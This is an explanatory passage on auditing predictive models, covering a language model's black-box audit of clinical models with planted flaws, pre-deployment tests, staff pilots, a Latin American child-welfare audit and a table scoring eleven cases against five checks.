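In Liu and Yang's main experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to find faults in models it could not see inside. It could only invent patients and read the models' predictions for them. The researchers began with four kinds of sound model, each in one version that predicted death within six months and another that predicted death or dependency at six months. They made three faulty copies of each of these eight models by adding a known error to its output. GPT-6 Astra tested all 32 without knowing which were faulty. This table uses invented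 patients to show what each error does.

| Planted flaw | Change to the model | Effect on one patient's predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated group | Subtract 1.0 from the log-odds of patients who meet two or three conditions, such as being over 75 with an irregular heartbeat | 20% becomes 8% |
| Reversed risk factor | Make a known danger sign, such as drowsiness, lower the risk by as much as it had raised it | 36% becomes 10% |
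| Implausible step | Add or subtract 1.0 above an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before entering the trial | 20% becomes 40% |

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 24 models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A fixed script found all 24 flaws, but its authors knew which three kinds to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself, but its instructions also named the three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would find a kind of flaw they didn't name.

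The language model also reported many problems besides the planted flaws. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check by program, 655, or 60%, failed the check. Most of those were real but minor. In 412 cases the audited model behaved as reported, but the effect was smaller than the check required, and in another 79 it behaved that way only for some patients. The researchers could not find the remaining 164 problems in the audited model, though some may hold for the patients the language model had invented. In 68 of the 69 successful runs the planted flaw came first on the list, which would help a user who knew there was a serious flaw. But the language model also listed problems in 21 of its 24 runs on sound models, and in 11 of those the researchers could not find the first problem listed.

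An audit through queries could have caught the asthma pattern, because it is a reversed risk factor. It would have had much more trouble catching the problem with the care programme's cost label. In a good forecast of cost, each serious illness raises the score, as a doctor would expect, and the formula may have no odd steps or neglected groups. An auditor could therefore describe the formula perfectly and find nothing wrong. It might flag the problem if told that the score predicted cost, but Liu and Yang did not test this. Their auditor saw no patient outcomes, and it could not have learned who was missing from the records or what staff would do with a score.

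An accurate description of a model can also be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra found 601 unexpected relationships in the sound models, but only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs. The method still has a practical advantage when a company claims its formula is a trade secret. The owner of COMPAS, for example, could let an auditor submit data on thousands of invented defendants without revealing the formula.

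### Tests on new people and with staff

A model can pass every test on its developers' records and still fail at another hospital. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth that had performed well until researchers tested it on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Its AUROC there was 0.60, rising to 0.75 after they refitted the model to local patients.

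*RISED* is a set of tests to run before a hospital starts using a model. In one trial, on the records of nearly 100,000 hospital stays by people with diabetes, a model's output barely changed when the same facts were coded differently. But the model had two problems that a single average would have concealed: its AUROC varied by 0.26 between groups of patients, and moving the alert threshold changed the decision for up to 49% of patients.

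Accurate predictions may still fail to help anyone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. In Wisconsin, a system that warned schools which pupils might drop out seems to have had little or no effect on those pupils. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that an advising programme based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Advisers there could offer help to students in trouble, which a warning alone does not provide.

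A pilot also needs a fair comparison. Liu and colleagues recommend asking what the office would do without the model, which might be to rely on staff judgement or simple priority rules. Amsterdam's tests of its own caseworkers provided this comparison and showed that the staff were biased as well as the model.

### The child-welfare audit that nobody published

In 2019 and 2020, the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, examined a national system for identifying children at risk in a Latin American country. The institutions that commissioned the audit received the report in March 2020 but never released it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the findings without naming the country.

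The system used 280 facts about each child and family to score 3.9 million children. Every month, local offices in pilot areas received lists of the children in the top 5%. The model was trained to predict entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families, but officials described the score as a child's risk of harm. The developers tried five outcomes and chose this one because the model could predict it best. A child in great danger could still have a low score if the authorities had never noticed them.

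The developers reported an AUROC of 0.94. At the threshold that triggered an alert, however, the model found only 73% of the children who were later separated. About 3 children in 1,000 were, so the figures imply roughly this for every 100,000 children:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated from family | 219 | 81 | 300 |
| Not separated | 4,781 | 94,919 | 99,700 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

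Only about 4% of alerts would concern a child who was separated. A caseworker who took the AUROC of 0.94 to mean that the system was 94% accurate might wrongly set aside one of the 81. The AUROC does not depend on how common the outcome is, so the auditors are wrong to say that the rarity of separation inflated it. Their better objection is that it does not measure performance at the threshold in use.

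The audit also found that developers had left children aged 16 and 17, and those with no information about their parents, out of both training and testing, yet the system scored them every month. The model gave heavy weight to facts that were too rare for it to learn from, such as a mother's drug use, which appeared in 0.3% of records. Indigenous children received higher scores than others even though the developers had deliberately left out indigenous status, and leaving it out had mainly made the difference harder to monitor.

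The audit compared how often groups received high scores, not how often those scores were wrong, so some of these differences could reflect real differences in risk. Outsiders also cannot check the findings, and the auditors have an interest in showing that audits are worth paying for. On their account, the case reaches the second evidence grade. They do not know whether anyone followed their recommendations, and they assume the system is still running. If so, families and caseworkers have gone six years without warnings that had already been written.

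Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospital staff that a patient may be getting worse, is public. It used 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the system's warnings were right for men but only 39% for women, and the system also missed a larger share of the women who were in danger. Hospital managers can read the recommendation to tell staff about these differences. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and South-East Asia, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

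### Eleven cases and five checks

"Did" in this table means the check exposed the fault, before or after the model came into use. "Could" means it probably would have if somebody had done it properly, and a dash means it probably would not have. Examining the label includes asking how people collected the data.

| Case | Reading the model | Examining the label | External validation | Error rates by group | Pilot with staff |
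|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost used as a measure of illness | – | Did | – | Did | – |
| Asthma in the pneumonia models | Did | Could | – | – | Could |
| Hospital cues in chest X-rays | – | Could | Did | Did | – |
| Chest drains in X-rays | – | Could | – | Did | – |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Could | Could | Did | – | Could |
| Dutch childcare model | Did | Could | Could | Could | – |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | – | Could | Did | Did | Did |
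| Latin American child-welfare model | Did | Did | Could | Could | Could |
| Glenn Rodríguez's COMPAS score | Could | – | – | – | – |
| False face matches | – | – | Could | – | Could |
| Copilot's invented football match | – | – | – | – | – |

Examining the label exposed the fault, or could have, in eight of the eleven cases, and reading the model did or could have in five. These counts depend on the choice of cases and on some debatable judgements, so they are not success rates.

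The cost label is marked "Did" for error rates by group only because Obermeyer's team compared the scores with patients' illnesses. Bellibatlu and colleagues write that standard checks for equal treatment could not have flagged this model. External validation is marked with a dash because a new hospital that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found the forecasts accurate.

Reading the model is marked "Did" for the asthma pattern, although the team read other models and never the network itself. Testing at other hospitals probably would not have exposed the pattern, because they also give asthma patients intensive treatment. Checking error rates by group probably would not have exposed it either, because the low predicted death rate among asthma patients matched the recorded one. In a pilot, though, a doctor might well have objected to a computer-generated recommendation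 to send such a patient home.

Rudin takes a different view of the hospital cues, writing that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have revealed that Zech's network was using details of the X-ray equipment. Heat maps did point to the metal letter, but covering it up would have left the shortcut in place. The table of training data was more revealing because it showed that pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other.

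Epic's sepsis model is marked "Could" under reading because its list of inputs included antibiotics, which might have made a clinician suspicious. Amsterdam is marked "Did" in three columns because its trial on real applications tested the model on new people, compared errors between groups and took place in the working office.

The Dutch model is marked "Did" for reading because the deputy ombudsman questioned its use of nationality years before the benefits office dropped it. Reading exposed the problem, but the people who could have acted on it failed to do so.

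Police could have discovered the danger of face searches by giving detectives trial searches in which the culprit was not in the database and counting how often they settled on an innocent lookalike. This would have shown how weak a face match and a line-up are as combined evidence. The trials could not have shown that Jalil Richardson in particular was innocent, but his timecards did.

Rodríguez's problem was one disputed answer on one form, which no test of average accuracy would have detected. With the formula, he could have recalculated his score and shown the parole board the difference. He would still have needed someone with a duty to correct the form, because the prison had agreed in writing that the answer should change but had not changed it.

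The football match has a dash in every column. A general test of Copilot would have shown only that it sometimes invents facts, which was already well known. To find out that this sentence was false, an officer would have had to check the club's fixture list.
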